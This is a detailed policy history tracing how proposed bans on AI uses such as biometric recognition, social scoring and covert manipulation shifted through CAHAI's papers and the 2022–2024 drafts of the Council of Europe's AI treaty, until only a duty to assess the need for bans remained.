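# How bans on AI uses dropped out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty

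## What the first committee said about red lines, 2019 to 2021

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty commits the states that join it to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't ban any use of AI, and Article 16(4) only requires each party to assess whether a ban is necessary. The idea of banning certain uses goes back to a committee that began work in 2019.

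The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, with 46 member states since 2022. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Committees of government delegates draft its treaties, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopts them. Each treaty binds only the states that choose to ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join many of these treaties, so observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan send delegates to the drafting committees. The EU also takes part, and civil society and business groups can attend and comment.

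This history involves three kinds of rule. A ban makes a use of AI unlawful. A moratorium suspends the use until certain conditions are met. A safeguard, such as an audit or a right to human review, allows the use under conditions. "Red line" is the committee's shorthand for a ban or a moratorium. In practice, a ban with broad exceptions can closely resemble a strict safeguard, and much of what the first committee wrote falls near the boundary between the two.

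### The test in the feasibility study

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers asked the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI's mandate did not include negotiating a treaty. Gregor Strojin chaired the committee, which split its work among three groups. The Policy Development Group, under Wolfgang Teves and Zoltan Turbek, worked on substance. The Legal Frameworks Group was to turn the substance into provisions, and the Consultations and Outreach Group was to gather the public's views.

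CAHAI's first major product was the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), dated 17 December 2020. Its test for a red line fits into one long sentence, which unpacks like this:

1. Someone assesses the risk of a particular AI application in its particular context.
2. The assessment finds a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law that is either "significant" or unknown.
3. Existing legal frameworks offer no appropriate way to mitigate those risks adequately.
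4. States should then consider new regulatory measures, or restrictions that permit only exceptional and controlled use.
5. Where essential, states should consider a ban or moratorium.

CAHAI asked governments only to "consider" a ban, so a government could go through all five steps, decide against one, and still have done everything the committee asked. The committee also didn't define "essential" or say who should judge it. The second step is broader than it looks, though, because it covers unknown risks as well as proven ones. CAHAI tied this to a precautionary approach, which means acting before the evidence is complete, for cases where the risk is high and there is serious doubt about whether anyone could reverse the harm. For those cases it explicitly mentioned "potential prohibitions".

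The committee gave two examples of what "might fall under red lines". The first was remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits) and other AI tracking, where these risk leading to mass surveillance or to social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them better or worse accordingly). The second was covertly manipulating individuals using AI.

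CAHAI would have allowed even these uses exceptionally, if a law specifically provided for them and they were necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to a legitimate aim. They would also have been limited to controlled environments and, where applicable, to limited periods. Much of this wording is familiar from European human rights law. Elsewhere in the study, CAHAI noted that the European Court of Human Rights reads "necessary" as requiring a "pressing social need", which is a stricter test than usefulness. A footnote added that states could lift a moratorium once prior evaluation, continuous monitoring, certification or standardised development gave sufficient guarantees.

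CAHAI argued for setting red lines by international agreement because a country that bans a use alone may fear that its developers will fall behind rivals elsewhere. Common red lines would remove that objection. This is a good argument for shared bans, but the committee proposed only a shared duty to *consider* them. Such a duty does little to make competition fairer, since each state can consider the matter and reach a different conclusion.

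The study's chapter on privacy also stops short of recommending a prohibition. CAHAI called AI-driven mass surveillance "not compatible with the Council of Europe's standards", about as strong a judgement as such a committee can make, but again said only that states should take protective measures and, where essential, consider a ban or moratorium.

### Ten uses in October, three examples in November

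The cautious wording was the result of a redraft. Two months earlier, the Policy Development Group had before it the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), a working paper of 13 October with a separate section headed "Red lines". The drafters wanted such lines for uses too impactful to leave unregulated "or to even be allowed", and they listed ten candidates:

- facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition, by states or private actors
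- AI-powered mass surveillance, including through location data and online behaviour
- tracking, profiling, scoring and nudging people through biometric and behaviour recognition
- social scoring
- covert AI systems
- "DeepFake and DeepEmotion" systems
- human-AI interfaces
- AI agents in charge of lethal force, military or otherwise
- autonomous agents that ration vital resources such as food, water, energy and health care
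- massive automated financial trading

The list was rough, since "human-AI interfaces", taken literally, would cover any chatbot. It was also softer than its heading suggests. The drafters wrote only that these uses "could give rise to the necessity of" a ban, a moratorium, strong restrictions or conditions for exceptional use, so a listed use might have been allowed with only a safeguard.

Other passages in the October draft were firmer. One proposed that the legal framework should "set out some red lines" for systems posing significant risks. Another called for a general prohibition on harming a human being or covertly manipulating a person's behaviour. The drafters also wanted independent audits of predictive policing systems before deployment, and a ban on police use of any system found to have discriminatory effects. Yet the chapter on legal options called only for "the possibility for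 banning" applications whose human rights violations could not be mitigated. The draft had many contributors, and they do not seem to have settled whether the treaty would contain bans or only permit them.

The group discussed the text online on 15 and 16 October 2020. The secretariat's minutes, the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), attribute almost none of the views to a named delegation, so they don't show which governments wanted what. Some members opposed the list of examples, and the group considered attaching red lines more generally to applications that breach human rights, democracy and the rule of law instead. Delegates also asked how red lines would work in practice, and argued that a line could be right in one context and undesirable in another.

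The difficulty is real, because a ban that names a technology will also catch harmless uses. The October drafters had themselves pointed out that the same image recognition technology may be low-risk in an amateur photo app and high-risk in medicine. But a general rule against AI that breaches human rights has a weakness too, because it forbids what human rights law already forbids and leaves open which systems breach it, a question that a list would settle beforehand.

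Moratoria divided the group less sharply. According to the minutes, someone said that a moratorium should not cover research and development but could be useful for concrete applications. Some members argued for moratoria where AI affects society as a whole, because compensating individuals, or even groups, might not repair the damage. The group agreed to redraft the section.

The next draft, which the Council of Europe dated 11 November 2020, followed within four weeks. It discussed red lines in the chapter on risks, under a heading about "Green and Red lines". Green lines were for applications that strengthen human rights and carry known, clearly minimal risks. The step-by-step test was nearly in its final form, and the only examples left were biometric recognition, other tracking and covert manipulation. The passage no longer mentioned lethal force, which fits a remark in the October minutes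 that the study covered only non-military AI. It also dropped resource rationing and automated trading, but the minutes contain no explanation for those two omissions.

Between November and December the wording moved again, in both directions:

| Point | 11 November 2020 | 17 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Green and Red lines to be drawn" | "A contextual and risk-based approach" |
| Measure short of a ban | "strong restrictions" | additional regulatory measures or other restrictions |
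| Last resort | "a (temporary) ban or moratorium" | "a ban or moratorium" |
| Examples | uses that meet the test | uses that "might" fall under red lines |
| Precaution | an approach to consider | the same, "including potential prohibitions" |
| Case for international agreement | in a footnote | in the main text as well |

CAHAI's changes in the autumn of 2020 weakened the text in some places and strengthened it in others. The committee removed the ten candidates and the general prohibition on covert manipulation. In place of that prohibition, it wrote that AI "in general" should not manipulate people, and it added a right to opt out of AI-enabled manipulation. But it also dropped the hint that any ban would be temporary, strengthened the language on precaution, and told assessors to ask whether using an AI system might carry a higher risk than not using one.

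### The "Possible elements" of December 2021

The Consultations and Outreach Group held its public consultation in the spring of 2021. The previous October, delegates in the policy group had suggested that the consultation cover liability for damage, ways to measure AI's effect on democracy, and the technology's opportunities and risks. Many also wanted it to reach ordinary citizens, and a co-chair of the outreach group suggested using radio and television. The other two groups took the results into account in drafting CAHAI's last major paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). CAHAI adopted the paper at its sixth plenary, held from 30 November to 2 December 2021, and it went on the agenda of the ministers' deputies for February 2022.

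The paper recommends a legally binding treaty. The Legal Frameworks Group wrote the paper's chapter on red lines, which has "prohibited applications of artificial intelligence" in its title and is four paragraphs long (18 to 21).

Paragraph 18 calls for a method of classifying AI systems by risk, using concrete, clear and objective criteria. Paragraph 19 suggests classes such as "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk", and describes how systems would be assigned to them. Every system would first undergo a short review. If it indicated relevant risks, a full assessment would follow under HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The full assessment could confirm or change the first classification.

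Paragraph 20 refers to a list of criteria later in the paper, including the system's purpose and autonomy, the number of people it reaches, how likely harm is and whether it is reversible. The last criterion is whether the system is a "red line" application "as established by domestic or international law". This is slightly circular, because the classification is supposed to identify the uses that deserve a ban, but it depends partly on whether the law already treats the use as a red line. The criterion makes sense only if CAHAI expected at least some red lines to come from outside the assessment, either from national legislation or from another treaty.

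Paragraph 21 deals with bans directly, and it has five parts.

**The power.** The treaty "should provide for the possibility" of a ban or moratorium, whether full or partial, on AI applications.

**The trigger.** The application must fall into the class of unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

CAHAI recommended that states also consider the possibility of moratoria on the research and development of certain systems, although two paragraphs later it recommended that research should generally be free. A year earlier, the policy group had heard the argument that moratoria should not apply to research.

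CAHAI said some uses of AI "may require particular attention, taking into account possible legitimate exceptions". These included systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people, or to infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly where this leads to mass surveillance. They also included social scoring that determines access to essential services.

The committee said states should consider a ban or moratorium only if they had objectively identified an unacceptable risk and, after careful examination, found no other feasible and equally efficient way to mitigate it. Review procedures should then allow the ban or moratorium to be reversed once the risk had fallen far enough or suitable mitigation existed.

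The biometric category is wider than in the 2020 study because it now includes categorisation and emotion recognition. Social scoring is narrower because CAHAI tied it to essential services. Covert manipulation is no longer named.

The threshold also rose, because the 2021 version required someone to identify a risk objectively before the process could start, while in 2020 an unknown risk was enough. The test changed from whether existing law could handle the risk to whether any equally efficient measure could, including one not yet enacted. The new test is much harder to meet, because a government that wants to keep a system running can nearly always propose another safeguard. The word "equally" helps those seeking a ban or moratorium a little, since a weaker safeguard would not count. The review procedures applied to bans as well as moratoria, so even a ban could have been reversed.

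### A list or a power

CAHAI never proposed a mandatory list of bans in its adopted texts. The Possible elements recommend that a treaty make bans possible, and the uses they name are examples for attention. The 2020 study is weaker still, as CAHAI only asked states to consider bans. The October 2020 working draft came closest. It called for a framework that would "set out some red lines" and included a general prohibition on harm and covert manipulation, but it was a working group's paper, and the group sent the red-lines section back within days. The adopted study does contain one duty that resembles a prohibition. States should reserve for humans any task that would risk violating human dignity if a machine performed it, though CAHAI did not say which tasks those were.

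The committee also did not settle who would have the power to ban AI uses. Paragraph 21 leaves open whether each party would decide for itself or the parties would decide together through the treaty. The 2020 study hints at the first reading. In it, CAHAI suggested that states tell one another which AI applications they had banned, which assumes that bans would differ from country to country. In 2021 it proposed a committee of the parties to support implementation, but did not mention giving that committee the power to prohibit anything.

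CAHAI, the preparatory committee, had endorsed a treaty provision that would make it possible to ban AI uses posing an unacceptable risk, with biometric systems and social scoring as its leading examples. The treaty's first draft, of June 2022, went further and banned named practices. When the negotiators later dropped those bans, they were removing something that CAHAI had not recommended.

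## The first draft of June 2022 and its list of banned practices

CAHAI's mandate ran out at the end of 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), started work on 1 January 2022 and had to negotiate a treaty. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave it until 15 November 2023. Each member state had one vote, and the observer states and the EU could take part but not vote.

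The CAI held its first meeting in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting, the delegations elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and vice-director of Switzerland's communications office, as chair for a one-year term, renewable once. Gregor Strojin, who had chaired CAHAI, became vice-chair. The committee unanimously recommended a binding treaty open to interested non-member states, and it asked Schneider to write a draft well before the next meeting in September.

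The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gives the chair of such a committee little power over substance. The chair runs the meeting, sums up the conclusions and can call to order a speaker who strays from the subject. Schneider could draft the treaty only because the delegations had asked him to. An ad hoc committee like the CAI votes only on procedure. On substance, it has to reach a unanimous recommendation or, if it cannot, make a majority recommendation that records the dissent. A ban in the chair's draft was therefore only a proposal to the delegations, and it could be dropped later without anyone formally voting against it.

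On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" with a binding treaty "focused on general common principles", "conducive to innovation" and open to non-member states. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) quoted the instruction that August. The terms of reference already contained the phrases "general common principles" and "conducive to innovation", and the CAI itself had asked for a treaty open to non-members. But the terms of reference had described a treaty "including notably" general common principles, so "focused on" narrowed the task slightly. Anyone who wanted a list of banned practices removed could cite the instruction, because such a list is hardly a general principle. The instruction didn't rule out bans, though, since a treaty can focus on principles and still contain a few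 firm rules.

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), headed "Proposal by the Chair", is also dated 30 June. Schneider can hardly have written it in response to an instruction issued that day, although he had been told at the Rome meeting to take account of what the ministers decided in Turin in May. The square brackets in the title show that it was still undecided whether the treaty would be a framework convention, which sets general principles and leaves parties wide choice in how to carry them out.

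The draft had 28 articles and was marked "restricted". It became public when the civil liberties group Statewatch published the leaked papers in an article, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 4(1) applied the treaty to both public and private actors, and Article 4(2) excluded only systems for national defence. Statewatch was therefore mistaken when it wrote that the draft's rules covered only AI systems operated by the public sector, although some provisions, including two of the three bans, did bind only public authorities.

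### A power to ban and a list of bans

Article 13 turned CAHAI's recommendation into treaty language. Each party would have to make it legally possible to impose a full or partial moratorium or ban on AI systems that posed an "unacceptable" risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but would not have to impose one. The conditions for using this power largely followed CAHAI's. The risk had to be objectively identified, a careful examination had to have found no other way to mitigate it, and there had to be a procedure for reviewing the ban so that it could be lifted later. The draft added that this review procedure must be independent.

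But Schneider's draft left out CAHAI's condition that the other measure be equally efficient. Read literally, the draft ruled out a ban whenever any safeguard, even a weak one, was available. This made the power to ban harder to use than the one CAHAI had proposed. A generous reader could take "mitigating" to mean reducing the risk to an acceptable level, but the draft didn't define it that way.

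The draft also left unclear how a system would come to count as unacceptable. Article 11 required parties to adopt a risk assessment method based on an appendix that consisted of a title and the words "Under development". The article called for clear, concrete and objective criteria for "significant" risk, which triggered safeguards under Article 12, but not for "unacceptable" risk, on which all of Article 13 depended. Once the method existed, the parties could revise it only unanimously.

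Article 14 worked quite differently. It had no risk assessment, no last-resort test and no review procedure. It provided that three groups of practices "shall be banned":

1. public authorities' use of AI systems "using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals"
2. social scoring, by public or private actors, that determines access to essential services and leads to worse treatment, where that treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to people's behaviour
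3. any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, pursue no legitimate aim and are not necessary in a democratic society

The ban on social scoring didn't cover all scoring of people. A housing agency could still rank applicants by whether they had paid their previous rent, because the data come from the same context, provided the resulting treatment was justified and proportionate. The ban would apply if the agency ranked them by their social media posts, assuming that housing counts as an essential service, a term the draft left undefined.

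The word "and" limited the residual ban on undemocratic public uses. Read literally, the ban applied only to uses that failed all three tests. Under European human rights law, failing one test is enough to make a measure unlawful. A measure that interferes with privacy, for example, must both have a legitimate aim and be necessary. An unnecessary surveillance programme with a legitimate aim could therefore have breached human rights law and still escaped Article 14. The drafters may have meant "or", in which case the ban would mostly have repeated existing law.

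Article 14 was very strict in other respects. The draft let states restrict only the procedural rights in Article 7, such as the right to human review of a decision, in the interests of national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. It allowed no such exception to the bans. Article 26 also ruled out reservations, the declarations by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from particular provisions, and amendments would take effect only after every party had accepted them. A government that objected to one of the bans therefore had to get the wording changed during the negotiations or stay out of the treaty.

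Article 18(2) required each party to provide "efficient procedures" for imposing a moratorium or ban under Articles 13 and 14. These had to cover the design and development of a system as well as its application. The draft didn't assign the procedures to a specific body. It required independent national supervisory authorities, but the tasks it named for them concerned risk assessment and safeguards. Requiring a procedure to impose the Article 14 bans also seems a little odd, since the treaty was supposed to have imposed them already. The most likely explanation is that each party had to implement the treaty through its own legislation, so a national authority would still have had to act against a particular system.

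### Police face recognition and the grammar of Article 14(1)

Whether the draft would have stopped the police from using face recognition depends on how one reads the biometric ban. On a narrow reading, it only stops public authorities from using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer "emotions of individuals", so the police could still match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. On a broad reading, public authorities may not use biometrics to identify people, categorise people or infer their emotions. This would have banned police face recognition outright, even in a search for a missing child.

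The grammar supports the narrow reading, since "individuals" could be the object of "identify" only if the word "of" were removed. But identifying an emotion and inferring one are nearly the same thing, so a drafter would have little reason to list both, which suggests the broad reading. The broad reading also matches CAHAI's final paper, which had mentioned identifying people, categorising them and inferring their emotions as separate uses. The draft's wording may be a badly shortened version of that list.

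People who read the draft at the time mostly took it narrowly. Their comments are in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the secretariat issued on 8 September. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, called the provision a "(narrow) ban on emotion recognition" and proposed a wider one. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, was concerned that the ban covered biometrics only for categorising or inferring emotions. It proposed adding the word "individuals" after "identify", which makes sense only if the ban did not already cover identification. But the Istanbul Bar Association suggested a limited exception for policing. That fits the broad reading better, though police forces might want an exception for emotion recognition too.

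The secretariat's description also supports the narrow reading. When it presented the draft that September, it spoke of "certain emotion recognition and social scoring techniques" and did not mention identification, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). This evidence is imperfect because the committee adopted the report only in January 2023 and with amendments (Council of Europe, 2023), when a revised draft without the list was already in circulation. Still, given the draft's wording, the secretariat's description and the views of most commentators, the draft probably did not ban police face recognition.

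The draft would still have regulated face recognition. Article 6 required a legal basis for any AI system in the public sector, and careful consideration beforehand of whether its use was necessary and proportionate. A party could also have used the power in Article 13 to ban face recognition unilaterally.

### The written comments

Seven member states commented in writing: Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Japan was the only observer state to comment, and the United States sent nothing. This short list is a poor guide to what governments thought, because in August the European Commission had written to EU countries telling them to hold back from the negotiations, according to a report by the news site Euractiv, cited by Statewatch. Sweden and Malta, both EU members, commented anyway.

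Japan raised the broadest objection. It listed sixteen provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and whose feasibility it doubted, including every paragraph of Articles 13, 14 and 18. So Japan objected to the bans and even to the power to impose them. The list also included duties on legal liability, data quality and human review, and Japan gave no separate reasons for each provision. It seems to have objected to binding detail in general, including the bans.

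Malta agreed that social scoring should be regulated, but thought a law about technology was the wrong place to do it, because such a law would ban only "the use of AI in that activity" and not the activity itself. Malta had a point, because if it is wrong to deny someone housing over an unrelated score, it is also wrong when a clerk works out the score by hand. But the argument supports a broader ban in another law, and the CAI's mandate was to write a treaty about AI. One could also reply that AI makes scoring a whole population cheap enough to be tempting, which is a reason to deal with the AI version first.

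Switzerland, the chair's own country, made a related point under the heading of "technology neutrality". It argued that the treaty should, wherever possible, regulate the harmful effects of AI and not the technology as such. It also wanted the treaty to build on existing international law, avoid stifling innovation and leave states as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms. These general comments can be reconciled with a ban that targets a harmful effect, as the social scoring ban partly did, but they are harder to reconcile with the biometric ban, which depended on the technique and the user, regardless of what harm followed.

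Sweden mostly asked questions, and one of them, why the drafters had chosen these particular practices, exposed an inconsistency. The draft treaty said the listed practices "shall be banned", but the draft explanatory report, the commentary that accompanied the treaty text, described them as "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention". That is very close to CAHAI's wording from 2021. Sweden concluded that the choice might not be final and asked how the committee would settle the list later if so. Either the drafters had turned CAHAI's examples into bans without updating the commentary, or they had never been fully committed to the bans.

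Türkiye found the draft too high-level. CAHAI had already worked through these issues in detail, it argued, and the CAI should build that work into its text, especially on risk levels and on the "ban/moratorium of certain AI systems". This sounds like support for stronger bans, but CAHAI had recommended only that bans be possible. Going back to its work could have produced more precise criteria and, at the same time, a weaker Article 14. (The European Commission made CAHAI sound firmer than it was, too. Its August paper summarised CAHAI as holding that applications with unacceptable risks "should be banned".)

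The clearest support for the list came from bodies without a vote. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, the Council of Europe's anti-racism body, welcomed the ban on social scoring. ALLAI welcomed all three bans but saw no good reason to limit two of them to public authorities, since private companies can be just as powerful, especially in AI. It warned that the draft could concentrate even more power in large technology firms. The jurists also wanted the residual ban to cover private bodies, arguing that human rights law already obliges states to protect people from abuses by private actors.

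ALLAI proposed the most far-reaching changes. Its version of the biometric ban covered identifying people, sorting them by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, and assessing their personality, emotions or intentions, with an exception for health care under strict conditions. It also proposed a new ban on AI that deceives people, materially distorts their behaviour or exploits their vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause harm. This ban would have covered the covert manipulation that CAHAI had named in 2020 and dropped a year later.

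Microsoft supported the broad direction of the treaty and took a middle position on face recognition. It argued that police should be allowed to use the technology, but only under strict legal safeguards: tests for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, a published policy on how and where police use it, and protection for freedom of assembly. It also proposed prohibiting uses based on legally protected characteristics such as religion, political views or race. On the narrow reading of Article 14(1), the draft's biometric ban did not cover sorting people by race or religion, so Microsoft's prohibition would have gone further in that respect.

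### The September plenary

The CAI gave the draft a "first preliminary reading" in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting. Schneider went through the draft chapter by chapter and invited questions, preferably general ones. Nobody was negotiating wording yet. The EU had no negotiating mandate, so its member states, which made up more than half of the voting members, could ask questions but not take official positions, including on the bans.

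In paragraph 35 of the meeting report, the secretariat called red lines a "sensitive question" on which the treaty had to respect the parties' "margin of appreciation", the leeway that European human rights law leaves to national authorities. The draft therefore defined some practices and, to remain useful as technology changed, gave parties the power to ban others. This explanation fits Article 13 well but Article 14 badly, because a ban without exceptions or reservations leaves a state almost no leeway. The meeting report also calls the listed practices "potentially prohibited", which is softer than the draft's "shall be banned" and closer to the explanatory report that had puzzled Sweden. The people presenting the draft may have considered the list less firm than its wording suggested.

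At least one observer, the business organisation International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), came away with that impression. In its account of the meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICC told its members that the treaty might eventually lead to bans on AI in certain contexts, and that how this would happen was "currently undecided".

Delegations asked about red lines and about the difference between significant and unacceptable risk, the distinction for which Article 11 had supplied only half the criteria. The Council of Europe report doesn't identify who asked or record anyone proposing to delete Article 14. It does record several more general positions that bore on the list:

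- Some delegations, particularly from outside Europe, wanted to agree on the overall direction before discussing details. They saw the treaty as a potentially global one that should also reflect non-European views.
- Some warned against burdening innovation and suggested caution about making individual provisions binding.
- Some wanted to concentrate on the public sector.
- There were also calls to avoid duplicating existing human rights law.

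The second position threatened the bans most, because it would have made them non-binding. The warning about duplication mainly threatened the residual clause. A treaty limited to the public sector could have kept the biometric ban unchanged and lost only the part of the social scoring ban that covered the private sector.

Schneider and the secretariat promised to draw on these views in an official "first draft". By then the committee had agreed to set up the Drafting Group, open only to potential parties, to prepare the text.

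## How the list disappeared, January 2023 to May 2024

Schneider's second draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was dated 6 January 2023. It had 38 articles, up from 28 in the original, and none of them named a banned practice. The words "biometrics" and "social scoring" didn't appear in it. The only remaining paragraph on bans, Article 24(3), required each party to "provide for the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban" on certain AI applications where the "competent domestic authority" considered this "appropriate and necessary". A state could comply by giving a ministry the power to ban AI applications, even if the ministry never used it.

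This paragraph descended from Article 13 of the June 2022 draft, the general power to ban. Nothing replaced Article 14, which contained the list, so the obligation it imposed was lost. Schneider also removed most of the conditions on the general power. An authority no longer had to identify an "unacceptable" risk objectively, find that nothing else would reduce it, or provide an independent review through which the ban could end. This helped governments that wanted to ban something, because any affected company could have used the old last-resort test to argue against the ban. It changed little for governments that didn't, since Article 13 had never required anyone to use the power.

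Some of the list's content survived as general duties. Article 5(b) replaced the residual ban on undemocratic public uses with a duty on each party to ensure that any interference with human rights through a public authority's AI was lawful, compatible with the core values of democratic societies and necessary for a legitimate public interest. This is arguably stronger than the old ban, because a use that failed any one of these tests would breach Article 5(b), while the old ban, read literally, caught only uses that failed all of its tests. Covert manipulation, which CAHAI had named in 2020, came back in Article 9 as a duty to preserve people's ability to reach informed decisions free from manipulation.

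The protection against social scoring was weaker. Article 8 required AI in housing, employment, finance and similar areas to comply with domestic law and applicable international law, so a state whose law tolerated scoring might not have had to change anything. Only the general articles on human rights and privacy still covered emotion recognition.

### The risk method becomes a separate document

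The June draft had an empty appendix for a risk assessment method, and HUDERIA was the candidate to fill it. In September 2022 the secretariat was still telling delegations that HUDERIA could either go into the treaty or stand alone. The CAI's Bureau, a small steering group led by the chair, chose to keep it separate at a meeting in Venice on 4 November, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Bureau Meeting, Abridged Report* (2022). The Bureau proposed that the treaty's text on risk assessment contain only a general duty to assess risks. HUDERIA would be non-binding guidance on how to do so, and a practical model would help governments apply it.

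Schneider's January draft has no appendix, though the full committee didn't endorse separating the method from the treaty until the following week. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), he argued at that meeting that both texts were complex and important enough to need separate negotiations, with the treaty due by 15 November 2023 and the method by the end of 2024.

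Without HUDERIA, the treaty had no agreed method for deciding which systems posed an "unacceptable" risk, so the trigger in Article 13 had to change. But the bans in Article 14 applied without any risk assessment, so Schneider could have taken HUDERIA out of the treaty and still kept the list.

### The Drafting Group

The dates show that governments did not remove the list in the closed Drafting Group, where they negotiated most of the treaty.

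The CAI decided to set up the group at its September 2022 plenary, though whether it formally did so is disputed. Statewatch quotes a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee took no formal decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. However, the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, List of Decisions* (2022), dated 23 September, the last day of the meeting, already contains the decision. The committee adopted that list before the meeting closed, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). So the secretariat probably didn't add the decision months later, though delegates could have adopted the list without clearly agreeing to every item on it.

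In January 2023 the committee upheld its decision to keep observers out of the drafting group. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and other observers had written to Schneider to complain of "having been excluded", and had asked to join the group or at least to watch it. Four member states had supported closer observation, and Schneider had invited the voting members to reconsider. To compensate, he offered observers a plenary before and after each drafting session, where they could propose wording, and a written rationale for each change. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, called the decision "startling" for an organisation that had promoted transparency in AI.

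The group first met during that same plenary, from 11 to 13 January, and worked only on the final provisions, such as signature and entry into force. The list had already disappeared by 6 January. According to a disclaimer on the revised draft, the chair prepared the text with the secretariat's support. Schneider had prepared the June draft, which included the list, in much the same way.

In Venice, the Bureau had scheduled Chapter III of the original draft, which contained the bans, for examination at the February 2023 plenary. The revised draft replaced that chapter about four weeks before the plenary, so the delegations never negotiated the wording of Article 14.

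Schneider apologised in January for circulating the new draft so late. He told delegations that they did not have to comment on its substance yet, and asked only whether they could work from it. They agreed, "without prejudice" to their positions on the changes or on the original provisions. Any delegation could therefore have asked for the list back. The reports of the next seven plenaries record no such request. This is weak evidence that nobody made one, because the reports summarise discussions in a line or two and rarely name a delegation.

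In February the committee also decided to publish the revised draft, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). At the same meeting, the secretariat raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential" in response to leaks. People often call the published version "the zero draft", so a reader who looks up the zero draft can easily find a text without bans and conclude that there never were any.

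### The clause in later drafts

The committee went through the revised draft out of order and reached the ban clause, Article 24(3), late. In February it discussed the preamble, the follow-up mechanism and the final clauses, and in April the definitions, scope, principles and remedies. The first recorded discussion of the ban clause was at the plenary of 31 May to 2 June 2023. The Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) mentions proposals for "an improvement or reformulation" of the clause but does not specify the changes proposed. The committee then asked Schneider to write a consolidated draft.

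His text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), appeared on 7 July. An asterisk marks the clause, now Article 15(3), as a chair's proposal that the committee had not yet discussed. The clause required parties to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses. The words "or other appropriate measures" were new, and a state could have argued that a mechanism for some milder measure was enough, even though "put in place mechanisms" sounds firmer than "provide for the possibility".

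The condition for a ban also changed. In January, a domestic authority only had to find a ban appropriate and necessary. The new draft required the use to be considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but did not specify who would judge this.

The October plenary didn't reach the clause. In December, delegations asked whether the clause was "sufficient to address the need to define 'red lines'", according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). They also discussed a duty to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible". These discussions were the closest the committee came, on the record, to reopening the question of firm prohibitions. Neither a definition of red lines nor the termination duty appeared in the next text.

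That text, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) of 18 December, repeats the July clause word for word as Article 16(3). The whole article on risk management is in square brackets, which shows that the delegations had not agreed on it, but they had not written any alternatives to the ban clause. The draft does contain three options for how far the treaty would cover private companies and several for national security, which were the main disputes by then. After the first reading in mid-2023, the EU's diplomatic service had listed scope, the detail of the obligations and the approach to risk among the key open questions, and had not mentioned bans (EEAS, *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*).

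The last change was the largest since January 2023. In the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the ministers' deputies sent to the Parliamentary Assembly in March, the clause is Article 16(4), and it only requires each party to "assess the need for" a ban, a moratorium or other measures. A state with no mechanism of any kind would have breached the December wording but could comply with this. The negotiators did slightly widen the grounds for such measures by changing "and" to "or", so that incompatibility with human rights alone is enough. They also specified that each party judges incompatibility for itself.

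| Text | What the state must do | What triggers it | Are uses named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, CAHAI's Possible elements | Nothing yet; CAHAI recommends that a treaty make bans possible | An objectively identified unacceptable risk that no equally efficient measure would mitigate | As examples: biometric systems, social scoring |
| June 2022, zero draft | Ban the listed practices and make other bans possible | For the list, nothing further; for other bans, an unacceptable risk and no other way to mitigate it | Yes |
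| January 2023, revised zero draft | Provide for the possibility of a ban or moratorium | A domestic authority finds it appropriate and necessary | No |
| July 2023, consolidated draft | Put in place mechanisms for a ban, a moratorium or other measures | The use counts as incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No |
| December 2023, second reading | The same, with the whole article in brackets | The same | No |
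| March 2024, adopted in May | Assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or other measures | The party considers the use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No |

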